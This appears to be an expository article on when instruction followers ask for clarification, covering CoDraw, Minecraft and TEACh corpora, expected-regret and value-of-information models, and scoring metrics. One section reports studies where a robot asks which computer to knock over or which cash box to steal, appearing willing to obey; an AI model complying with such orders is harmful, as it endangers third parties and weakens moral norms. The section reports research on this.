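# Asking for clarification in instruction following: why agents must ask, and how well models predict when

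## Clarification requests, instruction following and how predictions are scored

Instruction following means doing what someone has asked for in ordinary language, such as drawing a picture, finding a room or changing a computer program. Instructions often leave out something the agent needs. The agent, human or machine, can then guess, do something safe, or ask for clarification. A clarification request is an utterance that asks a speaker to repair or complete something said earlier. Linguists have studied these requests in human conversation for decades, and AI researchers have tried to build systems that make them at the right moment.

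Many examples in this field come from one game. In *CoDraw*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2017) paired people over a text chat. One player, the teller, sees a clip-art scene of children in a park. The other, the drawer, has an empty canvas and a palette of clip art, and tries to rebuild the scene from the teller's messages. Each piece comes in three sizes, faces left or right, and can go anywhere. In one game that El-Nouby, Sharma and colleagues (2018) reproduce in *Tell, Draw, and Repeat*, the teller typed "a dog directly under tree facing left". The drawer replied only "size". The teller's next message moved on to a girl in front of a slide and ended with "dog looks small".

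The teller is the instruction giver, who knows the goal and says what to do, and the drawer is the instruction follower, who acts. In conversation, a repair fixes a problem with something already said. The drawer's one word begins a repair, and the teller's last three words complete it. The CoDraw records do not preserve the timing of the drawer's actions relative to the messages, as Madureira and Schlangen (2023) note in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, so we don't know whether the drawer had already put a dog on the canvas when typing "size".

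Repair supports common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and believe they share. In *Using Language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that people constantly try to "ground" what they do together, meaning they try to make it part of their common ground well enough for their current purpose. CoDraw is designed to make grounding hard. The teller may peek at the canvas only once, so a wrong guess about the dog can go unnoticed for most of the game.

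An experiment with Lego gives some idea of what people lose without such exchanges. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, had directors explain to builders how to assemble ten small models. Pairs who could talk, but whose director could not see the builder's blocks, were much slower than pairs with the blocks in view. Another ten builders worked from a tape recording of their director, and made many more errors. They could rewind the tape as often as they liked, but they could not ask it anything. (A tape also removes every other kind of feedback, so the errors measure the value of interaction in general and not of questions alone.)

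### Ambiguous and underspecified instructions

An ambiguous instruction has several readings, and the follower cannot tell which one the giver meant. CoDraw has several kinds of tree, cloud, hat and ball, so "the tree" may fit more than one picture. One drawer quoted in *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2023) asked "which tree? apple or bushy tree?" An underspecified instruction may have only one reading, but even in context it leaves out a detail the follower needs to know which action the giver wants, such as the dog's size.

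The two faults often occur together. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) quote the opening instruction "a tree to the left a few inches from the edge", which gives neither the size nor the type of tree. They counted 2,274 opening instructions in CoDraw that name at least one picture without giving its size, and 240 that name one without saying where it goes.

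Context can remove either fault. For example, "the tree" is clear if the drawer's palette holds only one tree. But context can also mislead. In another game in El-Nouby and colleagues' appendix, the teller left out a noun and wrote "there is a medium in the center of the sky". The drawer offered "medium cloud", and the teller answered "oh sorry medium sun". A cloud was a sensible guess, but the drawer would have drawn the wrong thing by acting on it without checking.

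It would be a mistake to treat every gap as carelessness by the giver. Madureira and Schlangen, following Clark, assume that both players want to keep their joint effort low. A teller may reasonably leave out a detail if answering a question about it costs less than spelling everything out in advance. Nor does every request point to a gap. An instruction to put glasses on a dog is complete and has one reading, but a sensible follower may still check, since dogs do not usually wear them. (In that game, the dog did.)

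### Four levels of communication

Clark divides communication into four levels, each depending on the ones below it, and a conversation can break down at any of them. Clark and Krych illustrate the levels with a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Beth whether she was there "when they erected the new signs".

- **Level 1, attention.** Beth has to notice that Alan is speaking to her. If she misses it, she might say "Pardon?"
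- **Level 2, identification.** She has to make out his words. If "erected" is unclear, she might ask "Did what to the new signs?"
- **Level 3, understanding.** She has to work out what he means by the words, including what they refer to. Beth in fact had trouble here, and asked which new signs he meant.
- **Level 4, uptake.** She has to take up what Alan proposes, which in this case means answering his question. Where the proposal is an instruction, uptake means carrying it out.

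A failure at level 4 is easiest to see with an instruction. *Modeling the clarification potential of instructions* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2017) uses an exchange in which Ann says "Turn it on" and Bill replies "By pushing the red button?" Bill heard Ann, knows the words and knows what "it" is, but not which action Ann wants him to take. Her instruction implied a particular step, and his question makes that step explicit so that she can confirm or correct it.

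Success at a higher level is evidence of success at the levels below it. If Beth answers the question, she must have understood it, and so must have heard it. Benotti and Blackburn use this to refine Malte Gabsdil's test for telling clarification requests from other remarks. Once a follower has shown that an instruction is done, a request to clarify it sounds wrong. For example, "Ok, I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" sounds odd unless the question is about the next step. A test like this is necessary because grammar doesn't reliably identify clarification requests. Some, such as "medium cloud", have no question mark, and many questions don't ask for clarification.

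An instruction clarification request is one that a follower makes when they understand the words but cannot tell what action to take. By that definition, it belongs mainly to level 4. It is less certain what share of all clarification requests in instruction giving are of this kind. Benotti and Blackburn classified the 43 or so requests in a single randomly chosen nine-minute dialogue, in which one player guided another by voice through a virtual building. They placed 65% at level 4, 31% at level 3, 4% at level 2 and none at level 1. Kepa Rodríguez and David Schlangen had earlier put only about 22% at level 4 in a German corpus where one person tells another how to build a paper airplane.

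A gap between these figures is to be expected. In a study of task-oriented dialogue, Rieser and Moore found that the type of dialogue, the medium and the quality of the channel all affect when people ask for clarification and at which level. A typed game such as CoDraw leaves little room for mishearing, so more of the problems are probably in choosing the action.

Level 4 also covers trouble adopting what a speaker intends, which *Clarifying Intentions in Dialogue* (Schlöder and Fernández, 2015) distinguishes from trouble recognising it. The paper-airplane recordings contain both. A builder told to put some pieces "in between there" asks "in between how?" because he is willing but needs to know more. Elsewhere, the instruction giver responds to a builder's remark with "why below?", and Schlöder and Fernández point out in *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake* that this signals reluctance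 to accept what the builder has said. Research on instruction following mostly studies requests from willing listeners. Assuming willingness is a problem when an order is bad, because a robot that asks how to carry it out may imply that it is prepared to obey.

### Four tasks for a machine

A system that takes part in exchanges like these has four separate tasks. As the follower, it must decide when to ask, choose what to ask about, and word the request. As the instruction giver, it must recognise that a request has been made, or it will move on to the next instruction without answering.

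Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, define the first two as functions. The function for when to ask takes the state of the game (the conversation so far, the palette and the canvas) and returns the probability that the follower should ask now. The function for what to ask about also takes one picture from the palette, and returns the probability that this picture needs clarifying. In the dog example, a good system would give a high probability both to asking at that turn and to the dog needing clarification. It would still have to work out that size is the missing detail, and then word the request. Drawers used yes-or-no questions ("is girl angry?"), choices ("is she large or small"), statements ("i don't see a baseball available.") and commands ("describe the boy please.").

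Recognising a clarification request is much easier than deciding when to make one. A model that recognises requests can use the follower's message, and in CoDraw requests look quite different from the "ok" and "done" that make up most other replies. A model that decides when to ask has only the instruction and its context, because the follower hasn't replied yet.

### Learning from recorded dialogue

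Many when-to-ask predictors are trained with supervised learning, which uses examples labeled with the right answer. Researchers split recorded games into turns. The input for each turn is the conversation so far and usually the canvas, and the label is 1 if the human drawer asked for clarification at that turn and 0 otherwise. From the input, the predictor computes a probability of asking, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring that probability closer to the label.

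The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model gives a probability of 0.1 that the drawer will ask, the penalty is about 2.3 when the drawer asks and about 0.1 when the drawer doesn't. The algorithm repeats this over thousands of turns, and researchers then score the model on games it has never seen. The standard split for CoDraw is 7,989 dialogues for training, 1,002 for choosing between versions of the model and 1,002 for the final test.

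The label records what one person did, which is not quite the same as the right thing to do. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob that magpies are building a nest outside. "Awesome!" would be a good reply, but Bob says "Building what?" A predictor trained on that exchange gets the label "ask" and is penalized for treating Alice's remark as clear. Such a predictor is an overhearer model, which reads other people's dialogue and predicts what a participant did, without taking part itself.

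### Precision, recall, F1 and average precision

Suppose 11 of 100 turns contain a clarification request, which is close to the true share in CoDraw. A predictor outputs "ask" at 10 of the 100 turns, and the human drawer did ask at 5 of those 10.

| | Drawer asked | Drawer did not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor outputs "ask" | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Predictor outputs "do not ask" | 6 | 84 | 90 |
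| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the predictor's "ask" outputs that match a real request: 5 out of 10, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real requests that the predictor found: 5 out of 11, or about 0.45. A predictor can raise its recall to 1 by asking at every turn, but its precision then falls to 0.11. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

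Here it comes to 0.48. (Accuracy, the share of all turns predicted correctly, is 89%, which a model that never asks would match.)

That F1 of 0.48 is for the "ask" label only. The same calculation for "do not ask" gives a precision of 84 out of 90, a recall of 84 out of 89 and an F1 of 0.94. Macro-average F1 is the plain mean of the two, 0.71, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. Some studies weight each label by how often it occurs, which gives 0.89 here. The same predictions can therefore be reported as an F1 of 0.48, 0.71 or 0.89, and anyone comparing papers needs to check which version each one used.

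All of these scores depend on a threshold, the probability above which the predictor's output counts as "ask". Average precision (AP) needs no threshold because it depends only on how the predictor ranks the turns, from most to least likely to contain a request. AP is the mean of the precision values calculated at each real request in the ranking, each over that turn and all turns ranked above it.

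Suppose the 11 requests in the example stand at positions 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20, 28, 40, 50, 70 and 90. At position 2 the list has yielded one request in two turns, a precision of 1/2. At position 4 it has yielded two in four, and so on:

AP = (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5 + 4/8 + 5/10 + 6/20 + 7/28 + 8/40 + 9/50 + 10/70 + 11/90) / 11 ≈ 0.35

A perfect predictor would put all 11 requests at the top and score 1. A random ordering would score about 0.11, the share of turns that contain a request, so an AP is hard to interpret without knowing that share. Models can score close to 1 on real data when the task is to recognise requests. On the CoDraw test set, where a random ordering scores 0.113, Madureira and Schlangen's neural network reached 0.988, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, reached 0.978.

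## When asking is worth more than acting

Competent speakers rarely give complete instructions, even though these would make most clarification requests unnecessary. To give complete instructions, a CoDraw teller would have to type the size, direction and exact position of every picture in the scene. Much of this would be unnecessary, because the drawer would have guessed many of the details correctly.

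### Least joint effort

Clark's explanation is that speakers try to save work for the pair, not only for themselves. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) developed this idea from a game in which a director described abstract figures so that a matcher with the same figures could put them in the right order. Directors often offered a description they suspected was inadequate and let the matcher help finish it, whereas older theories held that a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that picks out the right object. One director described a figure as a man "holding his book to the left", and the matcher asked "kind of standing up?" Matchers asked for confirmation like this on 37% of figure placements in the first round, 12% in the second and 2% in the sixth, by which time the pairs had settled on names for the figures.

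Speakers may not perfect a description before they say it because they are short of time or because it is too complex to deliver in one piece. They may also not know what the listener will find clear, in which case extra care doesn't help much.

Some invented numbers show how the saving works. Suppose that spelling out a detail takes 5 words, that a question and its answer take 12 words between them, and that one follower in five needs to ask. Leaving the detail out then costs the pair 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 words on average, less than half of what it costs to include it. If three followers in five need to ask, the average is 7.2 words and the giver should have included it. (This ignores followers who guess wrong without asking, and their mistakes can cost far more than words.)

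The time and effort a question takes also depend on the medium. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) explain that the medium affects how hard it is to produce the words, wait for a reply and hand the turn to the other person. Changing speakers takes very little effort face to face. It takes a lot by letter or email, so people try to do more within each turn. Someone who gives an agent a long task and then walks away is closer to the email case, and has more reason to give complete instructions at the start.

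*Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Davies, 2006) argues that speakers save their own effort, sometimes to the pair's detriment, rather than minimising joint effort. Davies examined recordings of the Map Task, in which one person guides another along a route and the two maps don't show all the same landmarks. A careful guide asks whether the follower's map has a burnt cottage before giving a direction that mentions it, while a less careful one skips the question and risks the landmark not being there. If speakers minimised joint effort, Davies expected their effort to fall with practice, but it did not. Speakers took fewer risks and made fewer errors as they gained practice, and pairs did better when both people put in similar amounts of effort.

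Both accounts predict short instructions, so followers will meet gaps either way, but how they should treat a gap depends on which account is right. If Clark is right, a missing detail is usually one that the pair can easily settle later, whereas on Davies's account the giver may simply not have bothered to include it, and it may be hard to settle later.

### How unstated steps become questions

Benotti and Blackburn offer an account of what a follower could ask about a given instruction. It starts from conversational implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In Grice's example, one person is out of petrol and another says there is a garage around the corner. That reply would be pointless if the garage were shut, so it implies that the garage is open. Because the second speaker never said so, they could add "but I don't know whether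 it's open" without contradiction, and the first can ask "and you think it's open?" without sounding odd.

Instructions carry implicatures about the steps the follower will have to take. When the follower cannot settle one of these from the context and the task, they may ask about it. An instruction's clarification potential is everything that someone could ask about it, and a particular follower's clarification need is the part of this that they have reason to ask.

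Benotti and Blackburn work out the potential for clarification with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. In one of their examples, from the virtual-building game, the guide wants the follower to move a picture and says "put it on the opposite wall".

1. The planner's goal is whatever must be true before the follower can do this. The follower has to be holding the picture and standing near the wall.
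2. The planner starts from what the follower knows, and uses the actions that the follower believes are possible. It finds a plan: pick up the picture and go to the wall. The guide mentioned neither step.
3. The next stage tries the plan in the actual game world. It fails, because nobody can pick up that picture. The way to move it is to press a button.
4. The step that failed becomes the predicted question.

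In the recording, the follower did ask "am I supposed to pick this thing?" Questions also arise when the planner finds no plan, or finds several and cannot determine which one the guide meant. Followers also ask about a missing detail of the action, as when one heard "take the stairs" and asked "up?"

Benotti and Blackburn traced 85% of the clarification requests to an unstated step, a likely next step or a missing detail. The rest seemed to come from people forgetting what they had heard. Their method anticipated only 60% of the requests about unstated steps. It assumes a follower with a perfect memory, and real followers asked more often than it predicted. They describe the results as preliminary. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often the method predicted a question when the follower didn't ask one.

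Players in this game lost points for wrong actions, but the planner does not account for this penalty. For example, after a follower pressed a button and a cabinet opened, the obvious next step was to put the object inside. Benotti and Blackburn never saw a follower take such a step without checking first, and they suspect that the penalty was the reason.

### Expected regret

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the consequences of a mistake in a formula. Suppose a customer at a bar asks what drinks there are, and the bartender doesn't know whether the customer wants a soft drink or a cocktail. The bartender can list only one kind, which is quick but useless if it is the wrong kind; list everything, which is safe but tedious; or ask what the customer wants.

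The model has two possible customer goals, a probability for each, and a payoff for each answer under each goal. The right short list is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The full list is worth 1 − δ whatever the customer wants, where δ (delta) is the penalty for reciting it. The less likely goal has probability ε (epsilon).

| Customer's goal | Probability | List soft drinks | List cocktails | List everything |
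|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drink | 1 − ε | 1 | 0 | 1 − δ |
| Cocktail | ε | 0 | 1 | 1 − δ |

The bartender first finds the answer with the highest average payoff. For a given goal, the regret of that answer is the best payoff available to someone who knew the goal, minus the payoff the answer gets. Expected regret is the average regret over the goals, weighted by their probabilities.

When two goals are equally likely and the full list carries a penalty of 0.8, each short list yields 0.5 on average and the full list yields 0.2. The bartender's best option without asking is therefore to guess. The regret is 0 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong, and each happens half the time, so the expected regret is 0.5.

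If the penalty for giving the full list is only 0.2, the list has a utility of 0.8 and becomes the best answer. The bartender then loses 0.2 whatever the customer wanted, so expected regret is 0.2. If the penalty is 0.8 again but the customer is 90% likely to want a soft drink, listing soft drinks has an expected utility of 0.9, and expected regret falls to 0.1.

In this table, expected regret equals the smaller of ε and δ. More uncertainty raises it only while guessing is better than the safe answer.

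The last step turns regret into a probability of asking, using the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

Here c is the regret at which a person has a 50% chance of asking, and τ (tau) sets how steeply the probability of asking rises around that point. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated c at 0.18 and τ at 3.60 from their first experiment. These values give the following results for the three cases.

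| ε | δ | Best answer without asking | Expected regret | P(ask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Either short list | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Full list | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | Soft drinks | 0.1 | 0.43 |

The curve is shallow. It gives a 34% chance of asking even at zero regret, which can't be right for everyday requests. But the experiment had no condition in which the goal was certain, so the bottom of the curve is an extrapolation.

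### Two experiments with people

In the first experiment, 125 people read short scenes like the one in the bar and chose one of four replies. Customers were either equally likely to want each of two kinds of thing or almost certain to want one kind, and each kind had two or four options. When the full list was long, people asked more often under high uncertainty. When it was short, uncertainty made no credible difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list everything instead. The formula predicts this pattern, because listing a few options is a safe answer that takes little effort, which limits regret.

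Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that removing either the cost or the uncertainty made the model fit worse. But when both kinds were equally likely, people who gave a short list favoured whichever kind the scene had mentioned last, which the payoffs in the full model don't explain.

The second experiment, with 120 people, used instructions. In one scene, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet is a minor mistake. In other scenes the mistake was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask, to act, or to do something else.

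Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points once there was any uncertainty. More uncertainty had no measurable further effect (0.03 points, 95% interval about −5 to 5). Ratings for acting fell by 26 points when there was some uncertainty and by another 8 when there was more. Some of this drop may come from the design, since three cabinets gave people three separate actions to rate. Ratings for asking rose by only 4.5 points when mistakes had worse consequences.

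Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret this result as a soft threshold, where people first decide whether they know enough to act and only then compare the possible actions. The result still seems hard to explain with expected regret. If each cabinet is equally likely, and a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the regret of guessing rises from 0.5 with two cabinets to 0.67 with three. The fitted curve would then raise the chance of asking from 76% to 85%, but the ratings didn't change. This doesn't refute the model, because they fitted it only to the first experiment and the ratings record what people imagined doing. But people may follow a simpler rule for instructions and ask if they are unsure.

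### What a particular question is worth

Expected regret is an upper limit on what a question is worth, because it assumes an answer that removes all doubt, and real answers are often partial or wrong. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent values each candidate question separately, taking the average payoff after the possible answers and subtracting the payoff of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest value, and acts when no question has a value above zero.

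The bartender in the earlier example faces two equally likely goals and can recite the full list at a penalty of 0.2, so acting now is worth 0.8. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1 and the answer settles the matter, asking is worth 0.9, slightly more than acting. But if one customer in five gives a misleading answer, the short list that follows is worth only 0.8 on average before the penalty for asking. Asking is then worth 0.7, less than reciting the full list immediately.

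A question can also be worth asking when the agent already knows what the user wants. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats permission separately from belief. In its framework, a question has information value only if the answer changes what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or the worth of its later actions. For example, an agent may be sure which flight someone wants and still need to ask before paying for it.

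The burden of asking is harder to measure than these calculations suggest. Tsvilodub and colleagues mention time, effort, delay and the risk of looking incompetent to a superior, but they did not vary any of these. In one test of REVOIR, the agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a message carries no penalty within a word budget, and the penalty then rises to 1 at twice the budget. This penalty is easy to compute, but it doesn't reflect that even a short question can interrupt someone at a bad moment.

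### Irreversible and compounding mistakes

In the bar, a wrong answer is worth 0 and the customer can ask again. Many mistakes are harder to undo. Suppose the wrong action destroys something and is worth −10. If one goal is 90% likely, acting on it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, which is less than the 0.2 from the safe action. The best choice without asking is now the safe action. Expected regret rises from 0.1 to 0.8, so the 10% doubt that the bartender could reasonably ignore becomes a good reason to ask.

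Choosing the −10 is hard because, as Tsvilodub and colleagues point out, wasted time and a broken door have no obvious common unit. There is some thin evidence that people ask more when they can't undo an action. Madureira and Schlangen report that Benotti and Blackburn, in later work on the virtual-building recordings, listed irreversible actions among six features that may explain why so many of the questions there were about what to do. The list suggests an explanation for one set of dialogues but doesn't test it.

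Even a reversible action can become hard to undo once other work depends on it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They reason that a clarification loses value as more of the agent's actions depend on the missing information. If 60% of the actions so far depend on it, the clarification can be worth at most 40% of its initial value.

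Gulati and colleagues removed information from tasks for language-model agents and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The agents could not ask, so only the timing varied. The results were clearest for short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal. Agents with the full instruction had an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and agents that never received the missing information had a 40% chance. Supplying it at the 10% mark gave a 78% chance, supplying it at the 30% mark gave only 50%, and supplying it at the 70% mark or later made no difference.

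Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but seemed to do harm when it arrived very late. Agents that received it at the 90% mark succeeded 25% of the time, against 33% for agents that never received it. Some of these groups were small, with as few as five combinations of task and model. But in code-repair tasks, supplying a missing rule still helped at the 90% mark, with 68% success against 56% without it.

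### Orders that would harm someone else

The payoff table covers only the giver and the follower, but an action can also harm a third person. Even a clear answer from the giver doesn't make such an action acceptable, and asking for clarification can make the follower look willing to obey.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory with two computers. In one version, a person tells the robot to inspect "the computer"; in the other, the person tells it to knock the computer over. Both times the robot asks whether the person means the one on the left or the one on the right. Before and after watching, viewers rated how permissible it would be to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Both ratings rose more among people who saw the second version,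 by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The robot's question seems to have made it look willing to obey, and may have weakened the viewers' own sense that the act was wrong. Jackson and Williams concede that the order alone, or hearing the idea twice, could have had the same effect.

In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), 80 people watched someone tell a robot to steal "the cash box". The robot either asked which of two boxes to steal, or replied that it could steal neither because stealing was forbidden. People who heard the question rated the theft as more permissible, and were much more inclined to think the robot would agree. Since everyone heard the same order, the difference must come from the robot's reply. No group saw the order without a reply, so it is less clear whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened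 it.

The refusal came from a method that checks an order before asking about it. The robot simulates each possible reading and discards any that it cannot or is not allowed to carry out. If several readings remain, it asks only about those. If none remains, it explains why it can't comply. If exactly one remains, it states its assumption and goes ahead. For example, if someone asks for "the vase" and the robot is forbidden to fetch the fragile one, it says it assumes they mean the plastic one and fetches it. The method depends on the robot having the right list of forbidden actions.

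### Alternatives to asking

The robot with the vase states its assumption and continues without waiting for an answer. Jackson and Williams chose this design because waiting for confirmation would slow people down. Stating an assumption takes less effort from the person giving the instruction than asking a question, since they have to speak only if the assumption is wrong. But they must be listening and have time to object. Jackson and Williams recommend confirming first where a wrong assumption could have very serious consequences.

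An agent can also act on a guess and correct it later. A CoDraw drawer who doesn't know the dog's size, for example, can draw a medium one and fix it afterward. This works well if the guess is easy to change and somebody will notice if it's wrong. In CoDraw a wrong guess may go unnoticed, because the teller sees the canvas only once. On a long task, a guess gets harder to change with every action that builds on it.

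A safe default, like the bartender's full list, limits the loss to a known amount, but some instructions have no safe default. The usual candidate is to do nothing, which is a poor choice if the instruction was to turn off the gas.

An agent can also look for the missing information itself, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled these choices for several agents that share one person. They assign penalties to delay, each search, notifying the person and the time the person spends answering. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success, which falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

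Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works. They also show that no method of ranking questions that considers each agent separately is always best, because each question delays another agent's. Across 864 simulated cases, their policy for coordinating the agents cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The savings may be smaller in practice, because the simulations assume that people always answer correctly and that agents know the odds of finding the information.

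An agent must ask about an underspecified instruction only when the possible readings call for different actions, at least one reading is acceptable, and a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. Even then, it need not ask if it can take a safe step or find the answer itself, or if nobody is there to reply. Suppose an agent is told to delete "the old database" on a server that holds two. If the owner is available, the agent must ask which one to delete. If nobody is available, it should leave both alone until someone is.

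## Where the examples of people asking come from

Models that predict when to ask are trained on recorded dialogues. What "ask" means in those dialogues depends on how researchers collected them, including whether the follower could undo a mistake and whether anyone was there to answer.

### CoDraw

CoDraw is a large collection of spontaneous requests, which drawers made without a researcher telling them to. Kim and colleagues gave each drawer a palette of 20 pieces of clip art, including a boy, a girl and everything needed for the scene. The players take turns sending one message of at most 140 characters, a limit Kim and colleagues chose partly to give drawers more chances to speak. A typical game lasts six minutes and seven rounds, where a round is one message from each player plus the drawer's actions. A program then scores the canvas from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the original scene.

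Two of the rules give drawers a reason not to ask. They can move, resize, flip or remove any piece at any time, so a wrong guess is easy to fix. The other rule is the single peek, which tellers used in 92% of the games. As Madureira and Schlangen point out, a drawer who expects this may settle for an approximate picture and refine it after the peek. In their counts, requests make up 12.6% of drawer messages up to the peek, which leaves about 6% for the messages after it. (Fewer details are still open by then, so the peek may not be the only reason.)

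The corpus has 9,993 games and 77,502 drawer messages. To find the clarification requests, two annotators labeled the 13,727 distinct messages instead of every occurrence. They counted a message as a request if the drawer was probably seeking more information about an earlier instruction to act on it. They saw a little surrounding dialogue for messages that occurred only once, which were 89% of the distinct ones. They gave each repeated message, such as "ok", a single label without seeing its context.

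The annotators agreed very closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This means that people can easily recognize a request when they read one, but it doesn't show whether another drawer would have asked at the same point.

Madureira and Schlangen found 8,807 clarification requests, or 11.36% of drawer messages. About 59% of the games contain none, and the other 4,052 games average 2.17 each.

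In a second annotation, one person spent about four months recording what each request was about. Position, size, direction, the relation between pieces, and a child's pose or expression each came up in roughly a fifth of the requests. Questions about which of several similar objects the teller meant were less common. Most requests (83%) concerned only one of these topics. The boy and the girl, who each come in seven poses and five expressions, needed clarification very often. The game also has several kinds of hats and glasses, but these rarely needed clarification, perhaps because many palettes held only one kind.

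### What happens in the game when drawers ask

Drawers do slightly more on turns when they ask, and noticeably more in the next round. Madureira and Schlangen also measured how much the scene score rose in each round.

Drawers made 1.72 actions on average in rounds with a request and 1.64 in rounds without one. In the round after a request they made 2.11, compared with 1.59 in other rounds. The score rose by 0.59 in rounds with a request and by 0.53 in the rest. It rose by 0.53 in the round after a request and by 0.54 in all other rounds. The gain in the round after a request is larger only when the comparison is limited to games that contain a request, where the other rounds gained 0.44.

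The data don't show how much of these gains the questions caused. Scores rise fastest early in a game, which is also when most requests occur. The teller's next message often contains new instructions as well as an answer, so some of the additional actions may be unrelated to the question.

Comparing whole games doesn't show whether asking helped either. Going by the published totals, games with at least one request lasted about nine rounds and games without any lasted about seven, and both kinds ended with a score of roughly 4.2. Perhaps the questions achieved nothing, or perhaps drawers asked when their teller was unclear and the answers made up for it.

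Kim and colleagues came closest to testing this. They had people draw scenes from a teller's recorded messages, so these drawers could not get answers to their own questions. They scored 3.83, compared with 4.17 for live pairs. However, the recordings also included answers to the original drawer's questions and corrections to that drawer's canvas, which may have confused the new drawers.

### The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus

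Anjali Narayan-Chen and colleagues released the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus in 2019. It has 509 games in which an architect tells a builder how to make a structure out of colored blocks. Only the builder can place blocks, but the architect watches the whole time. A wrong guess does less harm than in CoDraw, because the architect will probably see it and object.

In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022) sorted all 4,904 builder messages into eight types. Messages that show understanding are the most common (1,296). The rest are verification questions such as "Is this the cross you wanted?" (1,021), instruction-level questions such as "What color?" (914), greetings (808), miscellaneous remarks (453), task-level questions such as "What's next?" (252), status updates (101) and suggestions (59).

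Shi and colleagues treat both instruction-level and task-level questions as asking for clarification. "What's next?" therefore counts as asking, even if everything the architect said was clear. It would not count in CoDraw, because it isn't about an earlier instruction. Shi and colleagues don't count verification questions, although a builder who acts and then types "like that?" may be checking a guess. In the data they prepared for their predictor, 751 of 8,877 examples (8.5%) carry the "ask" label.

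Other researchers have labeled questions in the same games differently. Instruction-level questions are 18.6% of builder messages in Shi and colleagues' annotation, but an earlier annotation put clarification questions at 26.4%, according to Madureira and Schlangen. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) uses a third annotation, which has 960 clarification questions and 999 confirmation questions. What a predictor learns to count as asking therefore depends on which annotation it is trained on.

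### Household chores and shared charts

*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) is a corpus of simulated housework that pairs a Commander, who knows the task and can look up where things are, with a Follower, who does the work and starts out knowing neither. They chat freely, without taking turns. The Follower has to ask a lot, but mostly because the game hides this information.

*Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents* (Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) labels these conversations with 18 types of utterance. Followers asked for further details of an instruction 675 times ("How many slices of tomato?"), which is about 4% of what they typed. They also asked for instructions about 4,000 times ("what should I do today?") and for the location of objects about 2,000 times ("where is the mug?"). Together, the three types make up roughly 40% of what Followers typed. Gella and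 colleagues note that questions to clear up an ambiguity are relatively rare.

About a quarter of the sessions that Padmakumar and colleagues collected for TEACh failed, and they left these out of the corpus. Kim and colleagues also left unfinished games out of CoDraw. Both corpora may therefore lack some of the conversations in which a question was most needed.

*ClarVis* (Bhattacharya and Di Eugenio, 2026) annotates 29 conversations in which pairs of people explored COVID-19 data together. They spoke instead of typing, and there was no fixed instruction giver. A conversational assistant drew maps and charts for them on a large display. Of the 6,927 turns, 445 (6.4%) are clarification requests. About half concern something on the display, such as "Is that June or January?", and the rest concern what someone said or what to do.

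Bhattacharya and Di Eugenio also trained models to recognize these requests. Their best model, a small language model called DistilBERT that also read the previous turn, reached an F1 of 0.66. This is surprisingly low, given that recognition is nearly perfect in CoDraw. The training set is small, and question marks are much less helpful in this setting. "This one?" may well be a clarification request, but "What other factors do we have?" is a question about the data. Drawers in CoDraw rarely say anything this hard to classify.

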